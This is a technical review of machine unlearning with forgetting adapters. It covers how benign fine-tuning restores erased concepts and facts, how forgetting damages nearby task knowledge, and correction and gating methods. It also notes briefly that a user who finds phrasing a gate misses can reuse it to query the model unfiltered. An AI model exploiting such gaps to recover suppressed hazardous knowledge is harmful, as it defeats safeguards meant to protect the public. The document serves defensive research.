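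| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this *concept resurgence*. In the celebrity tests, the fine-tuning images didn't show the erased people, so the model can't have relearned them from those images. A low score straight after unlearning also doesn't mean the score will stay low. EraseDiff's score on celebrities rose from zero after unlearning to 0.693 after fine-tuning.

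The fine-tuning used low-rank adapters, except after UCE, where it changed all the weights. UCE therefore held up against a broader kind of fine-tuning, and the researchers found no resurgence in a separate test with low-rank fine-tuning. UCE calculates its edit directly instead of training it. It changes the layers that connect the prompt to the image, so that a celebrity's name has the same effect as a general phrase such as "a celebrity". The researchers suggest that this direct mapping makes it robust. But on violent and hateful content, UCE's score was already 0.649 before fine-tuning and 0.670 after, so the change was small mostly because UCE had erased so little.

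MACE is the most similar of the seven to a forgetting adapter, because it combines a calculated edit with low-rank training that suppresses the concept. Its celebrity score rose almost tenfold. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause some resurgence.

Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods. The model also sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt asked for a retained one, such as an automobile instead of an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of 2,000 prompts for every method, but a test that prompts only for erased objects would miss it.

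### What the linear analysis explains

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues study a much simpler image model. Training adds random noise ε to an image x₀, giving

x_t = √α_t·x₀ + √(1 − α_t)·ε

and a single weight matrix W learns to predict the noise from x_t. The lower α_t is, the noisier the image. The forgotten concept occupies a subspace C, and successful unlearning means that W produces no output in C. The fine-tuning gradients span another subspace, S. With P_C and P_S as the projections onto the two, the paper proves that the part of the gradient in C has size at least

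2√(1 − α_t)·√γ, where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of P_S·P_C·P_S

So overlap between S and C pulls the weights back towards the forgotten concept. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss. In the best single step along this gradient, they move by at least the gradient's size divided by 2(α_t·λ + 1 − α_t), where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images within C. At α_t = 0.9, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 makes this minimum about five times larger for the same gradient. If the fine-tuning images hardly vary in the forgotten directions, the loss only weakly limits how far the weights move in those directions.

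The paper's bound is too weak to support its conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. Because γ is the smallest eigenvalue, it measures the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with C. Suppose C is spanned by (1, 0, 0), and S by (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first fine-tuning direction overlaps with C, but the second is perpendicular to it, so γ is zero and the bound doesn't rule out zero pull. γ is also zero whenever S has more dimensions than C.

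The gradient can be calculated exactly in this linear model, and the result points to a different explanation. The full gradient is 2(WΣ_t − √(1 − α_t)·I), where Σ_t is the covariance of the noisy images and I is the identity matrix. After unlearning, WΣ_t contributes nothing in C, so the gradient there is −2√(1 − α_t)·P_C, which does not depend on the fine-tuning images. The added noise covers every direction, including the forgotten ones, so a model with no output in C makes errors there. Any further training will correct those errors, and in the linear model this correction produces the resurgence.

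If the base model can already predict the noise in those directions, training has little to repair. If the same is true of real networks, a task adapter trained on the intact base would restore less than these fine-tuning experiments suggest. A linear model can't show whether it is, but the studies of language models and knowledge graphs below also suggest that repair is the cause.

### Repairing general damage with unrelated text

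In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made language models forget arXiv abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned them on unrelated text. They processed a hundred removal requests in a row with plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. They processed fifty with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material and also trains on retained examples. The table shows accuracy on the forget set in percent.

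| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 78.9 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| Yi-6B, WAGLE | 78.9 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WAGLE | 78.3 | 48.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, WAGLE | 76.4 | 42.6 | 49.8 |

The almost complete recovery in the first row is weak evidence that forgotten knowledge returned, because gradient ascent had wrecked the model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on retained text from 65.5 to 6.2 percent and reduced the score on a commonsense test to about chance. Unrelated text probably restored the model's general ability to predict abstracts and code, and the forget-set score rose with it. A model that had never seen the forget set would also predict much of it correctly, but the study has no model retrained without that set to show how much.

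The amount of fine-tuning data also mattered. Accuracy recovered to only 6.5 percent when the unrelated data was 30 percent of the forget set's size, but to 38.8 percent when it was 60 percent.

Unrelated fine-tuning restored between 4 and 7 points after WAGLE, which did less general damage. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is appropriate because WAGLE also left much more of the material it was meant to remove in place to begin with. The comparison is one more reason to check a forgetting adapter's retain-set score, since an adapter that reaches a low forget score by damaging the model broadly may be the easiest to undo.

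### Shared phrasing

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the form of the sentences in the task data mattered more than their subject, though developers would probably expect data about the forgotten subject to be the most dangerous.

They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned all of them. With a rank-8 low-rank adapter, they made the model forget ten authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets:

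- The *topical* set asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as their genre or their awards.
- The *syntactic* set asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but for authors the model was supposed to remember.

The syntactic set had a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the topical set, on a measure based on single-character edits between sentences. The syntactic set restored more forgotten names for all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topical set restored none of the names, while the syntactic set began to restore them after only a few updates.

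The researchers also fine-tuned a model that had never seen the ten authors. Its score stayed at 0 percent with both sets, even though the topical set contains the authors' names. The restored names must therefore have come from knowledge that remained in the unlearned model.

Fine-tuning again brought the answers back by repairing what unlearning had damaged. Yoon and colleagues split each answer into the standard phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss on the phrasing rose faster than the loss on the name, because the model had mostly lost the ability to start the sentence. Fine-tuning on other authors restored that ability, and the model then produced the name again. In line with the first-order condition, the loss gradient on the forgotten questions was also much closer to the gradient on the syntactic set than to the gradient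 on the topical set.

A separate experiment suggests that subject matter has little to do with how much a text restores, but it is weaker evidence that phrasing does. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found that text closer to the forgotten topic restored more, but its training sets differed in size, so some models were trained for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. But the similarity scores of those sets were also nearly equal, between 0.18 and 0.19, so this result can't show that phrasing was responsible.

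They also report that low-rank fine-tuning restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning did, which would be a concern for task adapters. However, the low-rank runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the full runs used 0.000002. Low-rank training usually needs a higher rate, but with a fifty-fold difference the comparison can't isolate the effect of low rank.

This matters to operators mainly when they screen task data. A search for the forgotten names would flag the topical set and pass the syntactic one, even though the syntactic set is more likely to bring the forgotten behaviour back. In the hospital example, a task adapter trained to answer dosing questions about unrelated drugs, in the same format as the forget set, might be riskier than one trained on notes that mention the old guideline. This would apply most directly to a task adapter trained on the unlearned model. An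 adapter trained on the intact base doesn't have to relearn the phrasing, but it may still make that phrasing more likely, which could be enough to bring the behaviour back.

### Subtracting what a retrained model regains

Some restoration is legitimate, because a model that never saw the forgotten facts might infer them from the new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) measures this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which use no adapters or text. These models store facts as triples, such as a person, "born in" and a city. Each person, place and relation has a vector, and a fact's score depends on its three vectors.

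The researchers deleted 10 percent of the facts, then continued training on true facts that included none of the deleted ones. They gave a retrained model exactly the same further training and defined *leakage* as

[M(unlearned, after) − M(unlearned, before)] − [M(retrained, after) − M(retrained, before)]

where M is the mean reciprocal rank of the deleted facts. It is 1 if the model always ranks the right answer first and falls towards 0 as the answer moves down the list.

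The same subtraction works for adapters. In the invented example from the first section, restoration was 23 points, from 12 to 35. If a retrained model scored 9 before its own task training and 11 after it, the leakage would be 23 − 2 = 21 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 35 − 11 = 24 points, which is 3 too many because the forgetting adapter had left the score at 12 instead of 9 before the task adapter was added.

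On the standard graph FB15k-237 with the embedding model TransE, the unlearning method GraphDPO leaked 0.044, which is 76 percent of the drop that complete forgetting would have produced. Another method, ZeroFisher, leaked 0.074, or 129 percent. These are worst cases, since the researchers chose the most damaging of 48 training configurations for each method and used its peak leakage.

Fazel and colleagues trace the leakage to vectors that deleted and remaining facts share. To forget where a person was born, an unlearning method moves that person's vector. This also raises the error on other true facts about the same person. Further training moves the vector back to correct those errors, and the birthplace returns with it. To first order, the deleted fact's score changes by

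−φᵀ·A·r

where r lists the errors that unlearning introduced in the facts used for further training, A describes how training corrects them, and φ is the gradient of the deleted fact's score. The deleted fact returns if there are errors to correct and correcting them moves the weights in a direction that affects that fact.

If a developer trains the task adapter with the forgetting adapter active, r in the formula contains whatever the forgetting adapter damaged in the task data. If the developer trains it on the base model alone, r is zero, and this source of restoration disappears. This conclusion needs testing because it extends a calculation about small graph models to language models, where each fact depends on far more than three vectors.

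### Making the forgetting last

The easiest remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite the forgotten questions in many different forms before unlearning, which cut their similarity to the syntactic set from 0.45 to 0.22. The loss on names then rose along with the loss on standard phrasing, and 50 steps of gradient ascent were enough to prevent any of the names from returning during fine-tuning. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring an average of 0.31 on the retained authors, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. A developer could do the same for a forgetting adapter without changing the rest of the training recipe.

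Fazel and colleagues instead build the expected repair into the forgetting loss. At each step, their method samples facts that later training might use and calculates how that training would move the vectors. It then requires the deleted fact to stay forgotten before and after the predicted move. An extra penalty keeps the scores of neighbouring facts close to their original values, which leaves less to repair. The method leaked 0.022 on FB15k-237 with TransE, half as much as GraphDPO, and ranked the retained facts higher. With the rest of the procedure fixed, removing the prediction raised leakage from 0.011 to 0.025. Adding any one of three existing deep learning defences to GraphDPO reduced its leakage by at most 11 percent.

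Invariance-based unlearning, which Wang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, similarly aims to make the forgetting last no matter what the model is fine-tuned on next.

The idea is simpler to apply to separately trained adapters than to fine-tuning, because the task updates already exist and don't depend on the forgetting adapter. A developer could collect K sample task adapters with updates τ₁, …, τ_K and train the forgetting update τ_F to minimise

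L_u(θ₀ + τ_F) + (1/K)·Σ L_u(θ₀ + τ_F + τ_k)

plus the usual retain loss, where L_u is the forget loss of the chosen recipe. There is no later training run to predict. The forgetting adapter might only learn to resist the K samples, so the developer would have to test it with task adapters that played no part in training. It might also need a larger update to withstand all of them, at some cost to the tasks.

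### When the task adapter stores the content itself

None of these remedies properly addresses what the task adapter has stored. If it has learned the hospital's old guideline from clinical notes, a stronger forgetting adapter may hide the guideline, but the guideline stays in the task adapter's weights and returns when an operator lowers the forgetting adapter's weight. If the hospital needs the guideline for its records, the operator may decide to leave it in place. Otherwise, the task adapter is the part to change. Retraining it on filtered data is the cleanest solution, but the operator may not have the data or be able to find every mention of the guideline.

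*MAAT*, introduced earlier, edits the trained adapter instead and ends with a repair phase.

The repair is necessary because an edit that removes the content and preserves the response to one task example can still disturb the responses to others, and only further training on task examples will correct that. For example, if the task adapter has a = (0.6, 0.8) and its b vector now carries the fact, it responds to the forgotten input (1, 0) with a strength of 0.6. Changing a to (0, 1.25) reduces that response to zero and keeps the response to the task input (0.6, 0.8) at 1, but it raises the response to another task input, (0, 1), from 0.8 to 1.25.

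The developer also has to decide whether to keep the shared forgetting adapter active while editing the task adapter. If only the task adapter is attached and the base model also knows the guideline, raising the loss until the model stops giving the guideline means the task adapter must counteract the base model's knowledge as well as lose its own. It becomes a second forgetting adapter, and running it with the shared one suppresses the same content twice, with more risk to related material. With the shared adapter active during the edit, the task adapter needs to lose only what it adds. The later repair should use task examples that don't mention the guideline, since training on the original notes would put it back.

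## When the forgetting adapter harms the task

A forgetting adapter can lower a descendant's task score even if it passed every check on the base model. Suppose a hospital runs a task adapter for clinical questions together with a forgetting adapter trained on a biology forget set, which describes how to grow and modify dangerous viruses. With both adapters active, the model answers fewer clinical questions correctly. The four-way comparison measures the loss, and the pattern of errors helps to find the cause.

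| Cause | Where the clinical score falls | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs nearby knowledge | Questions about viral infections | Whether a retrained model also loses these answers |
| The retain set lacks the domain | Clinical notes on any subject | Whether the forgetting update is larger on notes than on retain text |
| The update is large on all inputs | Everywhere, often on unrelated tests too | Whether the update is about equally large on all text |
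| Refusals spread | Questions worded like the forget set | How often the model declines to answer |

Knowledge closely related to what the forgetting adapter suppresses is the hardest to protect. A doctor treating a viral infection may need to know how the virus enters a cell, and so may someone trying to modify the virus. Their questions give the adapter similar inputs, so an adapter that suppresses one answer may suppress the other. This would hardly change scores on less related subjects, such as cardiology.

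Missing coverage in the retain set affects a wider range of questions. If the retain set consists of encyclopedia articles, training does not discourage the forgetting adapter from changing how the model handles the abbreviations and dosage tables in clinical notes. The operator can check for this by measuring the size of the forgetting update relative to the frozen layer's output, ‖u_F(x)‖/‖W₀x‖. Ratios of 0.30 on the forget set, 0.02 on retain text and 0.15 on clinical notes would suggest missing coverage. A ratio near 0.20 on all three would suggest that the update is too broad.

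A broad update can lower the task score while leaving the base model's retain score unchanged. The retain loss penalises only changes in the base model's answers, so the forgetting adapter can write large values in directions that hardly affect those answers. A task adapter in a later layer may read exactly those directions. This interaction is the T₂F₁x term from the two-layer calculation.

Refusals spread because "I don't know" fits almost any question. Suppose the forgetting adapter adds 5 to the score of a refusal on a forgotten question, and a clinical question with similar wording triggers it half as strongly, adding 2.5. If the correct clinical answer was only 2 ahead of the refusal, the model now outputs the refusal instead. The model may still rank the correct answer above the wrong ones, which the operator can check by having it choose from a list of options that doesn't include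 a refusal.

The experiments below measure damage to a model's other knowledge and abilities. None of them adds a separately trained task adapter, so they are indirect evidence of how much a forgetting adapter harms task performance.

### Facts that appear in both sets

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), provides the clearest measurements of damage to nearby knowledge. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors, and each document is written in a different style, such as an interview or a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more of its own. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents, then tested nine methods of making it forget one of them. The model should forget that document's twelve professors but remember the sixty shared ones, because the other four documents still describe them.

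The table shows five of the methods. The three fact columns give ROUGE-L scores out of 100, which measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. General ability is the average score on six standard benchmarks.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the other documents | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
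| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO, which treats forget examples as answers to avoid | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU, which pushes activations on forget text in random directions | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Subtracted task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU, gradient ascent followed by subtraction | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

Subtracting a task vector left general ability almost intact but cut the model's score on shared facts by more than a third. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that subtracting an aligned task also damages the task to be kept. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have missed the drop in shared facts. The averages on those benchmarks also tend to understate damage, because several of the tests are multiple-choice.

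Jeung and colleagues stopped each method at the first epoch in which the score on facts from the other documents fell below 70, so some damage to that score is built into the design. They set no such rule for shared facts, yet with all nine methods the score on shared facts fell further, relative to the retrained model, than the score on facts from the other documents, although the difference was negligible for RMU.

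Adding a retain loss, which penalizes changes to the model's predictions on retained text, raised gradient ascent's score on shared facts from 50.7 to 56.2, with almost the same amount of forgetting. That is still far below 98.3, even though the retained text contained all of those facts. In the hospital example, adding medical textbooks to the retain set would probably help, but might not preserve the answers closest to the forget set.

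### Low-rank and full training compared

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training only an adapter protects neighbouring knowledge in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* They made Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes text and images, forget facts about 250 real people, places, films and other subjects. A retain test covered 500 related subjects. They ran each of four training methods twice, once changing all the weights and once with a rank-32 adapter. The table shows accuracy in percent when both training and testing used images.

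| Method | Forget set, full training | Forget set, adapter | Retain set, full training | Retain set, adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 82.6 | 82.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 70.6 |
| DPO, which teaches a preference for false answers | 56.0 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| NPO | 45.2 | 58.4 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Refusal training | 48.8 | 60.5 | 69.9 | 76.2 |

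Across all combinations of text and images, full training lowered forget accuracy by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than the adapter did, and retain accuracy by 5.3 to 9.1 points more. The adapter may have caused less damage because it changed the model less. With NPO, the adapter lowered forget accuracy by 24.2 points and retain accuracy by 7.1, while full training lowered them by 37.4 and 14.7. The adapter lost less retain accuracy per point of forgetting, but the last points of forgetting may do the most damage with either kind of training. Comparing the two at equal forget accuracy would show whether the adapter is less damaging for the same amount of forgetting.

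In Liu and colleagues' experiments, refusal training did less harm to neighbouring knowledge than gradient ascent or NPO, so refusals don't necessarily spread far. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, a model that had learned to refuse in text scored 73.6, compared with 74.3 for the original model. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 68.5. These scores measure accuracy, though, which doesn't distinguish refusals from other wrong answers. The training data also contained no retain examples, and including them might have prevented some of the damage with every method.

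A forgetting adapter can harm performance on a new input format even when the forgetting doesn't carry over to that format. Training an adapter with gradient ascent on text lowered accuracy on questions with images by 3.6 points for the forgotten subjects and by 8.0 points for the related ones. A descendant that works with scanned reports could therefore perform worse at its task because of a forgetting adapter trained on plain text, and still reveal much of the forgotten material.

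### Several tasks in one adapter

The experiment that comes closest to measuring how much forgetting harms a task is in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026). Huang, Chen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, with one LoRA shared across all tasks, to label the objects in an image pixel by pixel, estimate depth, and estimate which way surfaces face. They then removed the object labels for 10 percent of the training images but kept the other two kinds of label.

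Depth estimation should not have changed, but SSD, an existing method that weakens the weights most closely tied to the forget data, lowered depth accuracy on the retained images from 0.857 to 0.493. A version of gradient ascent with a retain term lowered it only to 0.832, and the researchers' own method only to 0.850. The choice of method therefore mattered far more than the fact that the tasks shared an adapter.

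Huang and colleagues also show that some interference remains even with perfect unlearning. If the developer retrains without the forget set, the loss on a retained example changes by approximately

ρ · ∇ℓᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L_f

where ρ is the size of the forget set divided by the size of the retain set, ∇ℓ is the example's gradient, ∇L_f is the gradient of the forget set, and H is the curvature of the retain loss. The change can be large when the two gradients overlap in a direction where H is small, meaning that the retained data hardly constrain the weights there. The formula covers examples in the retain set, so it gives no guarantee for a descendant's task.

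The curvature of the retain loss also determines the least harmful way to forget. Suppose this curvature is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the forget gradient is (1, 1). To raise the forget loss by 1, a step along the gradient moves the weights by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the retain loss by 1.25. The best step, (0.1, 0.9), raises the forget loss by the same amount but the retain loss by only 0.45, because it moves the weights mostly in the direction where retained behaviour is least sensitive.

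Their method approximates this by removing from each forget gradient the parts that align with gradients from retained data. When they left retained examples of object labelling out of that step, object-labelling accuracy on the retained images fell from 0.871 to 0.280, while depth and surface estimates hardly changed. The drop shows the effect of missing coverage, although object labelling was also the task being unlearned and so the most vulnerable. Leaving out the depth and surface labels of the affected images did much less damage.

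The researchers mention separate task adapters as an alternative, since deleting an adapter would remove its task, but they point out that the shared base model may still contain the information. They did not test this arrangement.

### Keeping the update away from retained inputs

In a single linear layer trained with squared error, the curvature depends only on the layer's inputs. It is large in directions where retained inputs have a lot of energy and zero where they have none. A developer can therefore protect retained behaviour by recording activations, without computing gradients for the retain set.

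Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, do this with a method called UUE. Its adapters sit after the feed-forward part of selected middle layers and change that part's output h to (I + E)h, where E starts at zero. Training has four steps:

1. Run the retain set through the model, collect the outputs h as the columns of a matrix H_R, and compute H_R·H_Rᵀ. Its eigenvectors are directions in the layer, and each eigenvalue is the retained energy in that direction.
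2. Keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ. Let N be the projection onto them.
3. For each token of a forget example, find a small change δ to h that makes the original answer more likely. Set the target at the opposite point, −(h + δ).
4. Choose the E that brings the outputs closest to their targets, with a penalty λ‖E‖² on its size and the requirement that E = EN.

The requirement in step 4 makes the update respond only to the directions N lets through. On the retain set, its total effect satisfies ‖E·H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖. A formula gives the best E directly. A low-rank version, UUE-L, sets E = QPN and finds the thin matrices Q and P by gradient descent.

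The projection also limits forgetting. For a single forgotten token, solving step 4 gives

E·h = (q / (q + λ)) · (target − h), with q = ‖N·h‖²

so the fraction q/(q + λ) is how far the output moves towards its target. Suppose h has length 1 and λ is 0.1. If the retain set doesn't use h's direction at all, q is 1 and the output moves 91 percent of the way. If 36 percent of h's energy lies in protected directions, q is 0.64 and it moves 86 percent. If 99 percent does, q is 0.01 and it moves only 9 percent. With q at zero, no permitted update can affect the token.

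On TOFU's smallest split, forgetting only slightly harmed performance on retained questions. With the small model Phi-1.5 and γ at 0.01, UUE reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones from 0.953 to 0.318, while the overlap on retained questions fell from 0.929 to 0.923. Lowering γ to 0.001 protected more directions but left the overlap with forgotten answers slightly higher, at 0.332. Raising γ to 0.1 reduced the overlap on retained questions to 0.908 with almost no gain in forgetting.

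Wang and colleagues also varied how many general-knowledge passages the retain set contained. Retained performance was stable under moderate cuts but declined when few passages remained. Forgetting hardly changed, so the score on the forget set wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The results on hazardous knowledge are closer to the hospital's situation and less reassuring. On Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, UUE-L cut accuracy on biosecurity questions from 64.5 to 35.8 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 60.8 to 49.3 percent. The researchers report that they focused this test on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The retained text came from Wikipedia. RMU reduced MMLU accuracy further, to 42.4 percent, and removed less biosecurity knowledge. On the larger Yi-34B, UUE lowered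 MMLU accuracy by less than 2 points, but the model still answered 45.2 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly.

An 11-point loss on related subjects could come from missing coverage or from knowledge the two subjects share, and these scores can't distinguish between those causes. A medical descendant might lose more or less.

Wang and colleagues argue that training a model to give a fixed refusal distorts its representations unnecessarily, so they avoid it. Their comparison only partly supports their argument. On TOFU's 5 percent split, a baseline trained to say "I don't know" lowered the retained score of Phi-1.5 from 0.929 to 0.717, more than gradient ascent did. On the larger Llama-2-7B, the retained score was 0.872 with this baseline and 0.660 with gradient ascent.

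### Correcting a finished forgetting adapter

An operator who receives a finished forgetting adapter can't add a projection to its training, but can still correct its weights. SAGE, a method by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, takes any completed unlearning update and weakens its response to retained inputs:

1. For each adapted matrix, take the update Δ, the difference between the unlearned and the original weights.
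2. Run a small retain sample, 128 examples by default, through the base model and record the inputs to that matrix.
3. Find the main directions of these inputs by SVD and keep enough of them to cover 90 percent of the energy. Let σ_i be the singular value of direction i.
4. Multiply the part of Δ that reads direction i by 1/(1 + λσ_i²), and leave the rest unchanged.
5. Multiply the whole corrected update by a coefficient α, chosen on separate forget examples so that it forgets about as much as before.

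Step 4 exactly solves an optimization problem that balances staying close to the original update against having little effect on the recorded inputs. UUE blocks protected directions completely, while SAGE weakens each one according to how much the retained inputs use it.

In the two-dimensional example, the forgetting adapter has a = (1, 0), so it responds with strength 1 to the forgotten input (1, 0) and 0.6 to the task input (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the retained inputs all lie along (0.6, 0.8) and λσ² is 4, so the correction keeps a fifth of the response in that direction. This changes a to (0.712, −0.384). The response to the task input falls to 0.12, but the response to the forgotten input also falls to 0.712. Setting α to 1.4 brings forgetting back to full strength and leaves a response of 0.17 on the task input, less than a third of the original 0.6.

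The damage can reappear on other inputs. The original adapter did not respond to the input (0, 1), but the corrected and rescaled one responds with strength −0.54. If a task depends on such inputs and no retained example contains them, the correction makes performance on that task worse.

Zhang and colleagues applied SAGE to six unlearning methods on TOFU, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. On average, a measure of how much retained text the models could still reproduce rose from 0.587 to 0.741, while the same measure on forgotten text fell slightly, from 0.127 to 0.123. For models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge, the average MMLU score rose from 49.6 to 52.1 percent.

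Some updates did too much damage for SAGE to repair. On TOFU's 5 percent split with the 1-billion-weight model, NPO had lowered the measure of retained performance from 0.736 to 0.131, and SAGE raised it only to 0.180. In one test on news articles, SAGE made retained performance slightly worse.

On the 3-billion-weight model, the correction took about 9 minutes and under 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 22 to 38 minutes and over 100 gigabytes for the original unlearning. It also worked with little data. In one setting, the retained measure rose from 0.627 before the correction to 0.713 with 16 retain examples and 0.734 with 128. But the calibration examples came from the same kind of data as the test, so a small sample of invented biographies may protect other invented biographies and still not protect clinical notes at all.

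### Using the descendant's own inputs

For a descendant, the obvious fix is to collect activations from its task. Neither method needs labels or gradients for the protected data, so a sample of ordinary clinical questions would do. With SAGE's formula, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. Run the task inputs through the base model with the task adapter active and record the inputs x to each layer that carries the forgetting adapter.
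2. Compute C_T, the average of xxᵀ over the task tokens, and C_R, the same average over the original retain set.
3. Replace A_F with A_F(I + λ(C_R + μC_T))⁻¹, where μ sets how much the task counts.
4. Rescale the adapter on forgotten questions with both adapters active, then repeat the four-way comparison.

The corrected adapter keeps its original rank, and B_F stays the same for every descendant, so the operator only needs to store a new A_F for each one. Dropping C_R would give the task more room but leave everything else unprotected. A clinical assistant still has to write plain sentences and do arithmetic, and a sample of clinical questions might not cover these abilities well.

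The correction undoes more of the forgetting when the task closely resembles the forgotten material. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between the two inputs is 0.6 and the correction works well. If the task is clinical virology and the cosine is 0.95, the same fivefold reduction lowers the response to the task input to 0.28, so α has to be 3.6. The response to the forgotten input then drops only from 0.95 to 0.68, while the response to inputs perpendicular to the forgotten one rises from 0.31 to 1.12. The operator gets little forgetting and risks more damage elsewhere.

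Zhang and colleagues define a measure that can show this in advance. For each matrix, they take the share of the update's squared effect that the correction removes on retained inputs and subtract the share it removes on forgotten inputs. With task inputs in place of retained ones, the result is 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47 for the first task and 0.96 − 0.92 = 0.04 for clinical virology. A value near zero means the correction weakens forgetting almost as much as it protects the task.

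The correction reduces the adapter's response in the directions used for clinical questions. Even if forgetting scores are equal, the adapter may therefore also fail to suppress forgotten material when someone asks for it in the style of a clinical question. The forget set used for rescaling should include requests phrased this way.

Neither UUE nor SAGE includes this test, and both use retain data chosen for the original model. Zhang and Zhou used a similar approach between ordinary task adapters, which reduced interference but did not eliminate it. A direct test would compare three forgetting adapters: the original, one corrected on retain data, and one corrected on both retain and task data. All three would be scaled to the same level of forgetting with the task adapter active. The comparison should include one task close to the forget set and one far from it, because the calculation above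 predicts a useful gain only for the distant task.

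## Switching the forgetting adapter on only when it is needed

Correcting a forgetting adapter's weights reduces its effect on task inputs, but the adapter still runs on all of them. With *gating*, a detector scores each input and uses the score to set the forgetting adapter's coefficient, so most task inputs pass through only the base model and the task adapter.

### The gate and its two errors

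For a prompt p, the gate multiplies the forgetting adapter's coefficient by a number g(p) between 0 and 1:

h = W₀x + g(p)·s_F·B_F·A_F·x + s_T·B_T·A_T·x

A hard gate outputs only 0 or 1, while a soft gate can output any value from 0 to 1. In the simplest design, the detector scores the whole prompt once, and every layer uses the same g.

The gate can make two errors. In a *miss*, it stays shut on a forgotten question. In a *false alarm*, it opens on a task input. Let m and f be the rates of the two errors for a hard gate. If the errors fall evenly on easy and hard questions, then

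forgotten score = (1 − m)·F_both + m·F_task

task score = (1 − f)·T_task + f·T_both

where "both" means the model with both adapters and "task" the model with the task adapter alone. In the invented example from the first section, the forgotten scores are 35 and 82, and the task scores are 62 and 70. With 4 percent misses and 2 percent false alarms, the gated model scores 36.9 on forgotten questions and 69.8 on the task. The task cost almost disappears, from 8 points to 0.2. Restoration gets slightly worse, because the gate can only switch the forgetting adapter off.

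With the gate, however, the operator can use a stronger forgetting adapter and lose less task performance. At a forgetting weight of 1.5, the scores in the invented search table were 17 on forgotten questions and 54 on the task. Adding the same gate changes them to 19.6 and 69.7. The best fixed pair that kept the forgotten score below 20 reached only 59 on the task.

The gate's misses limit how low the forgotten score can go. Even with a perfect forgetting adapter, the score here would be 0.04 × 82 = 3.3 points. Real misses are also unlikely to be random. A user who finds a wording that the gate misses can reuse it to query the model with the forgetting adapter off.

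False alarms matter because requests about the forgotten material are usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests concern that material, the gate correctly opens for 96 of them and mistakenly opens for 1,998 others, so more than 95 percent of activations are false alarms. That may be acceptable if each false alarm only slightly lowers the quality of an answer. It's harder to accept if the adapter makes the model refuse outright, or if most of the false alarms come from one hospital's virology ward.

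### A rank-one eraser with a gate

The closest published demonstration of carrying a forgetting adapter over to descendant models comes from image generation. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a module called a concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM), which erases one concept, such as Snoopy or the style of Van Gogh. They trained most SPMs on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes an image by repeatedly predicting and removing the noise in it.

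In each linear or convolutional layer of the noise-predicting network, the module adds a rank-1 update:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx)·v_sig

The forgetting adapter in the two-dimensional example has this form, with v_reg as the vector a and v_sig as b. The module adds about 0.05 percent to the model's parameters. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse, ranks of 2, 4 and 8 showed no clear advantage over rank 1.

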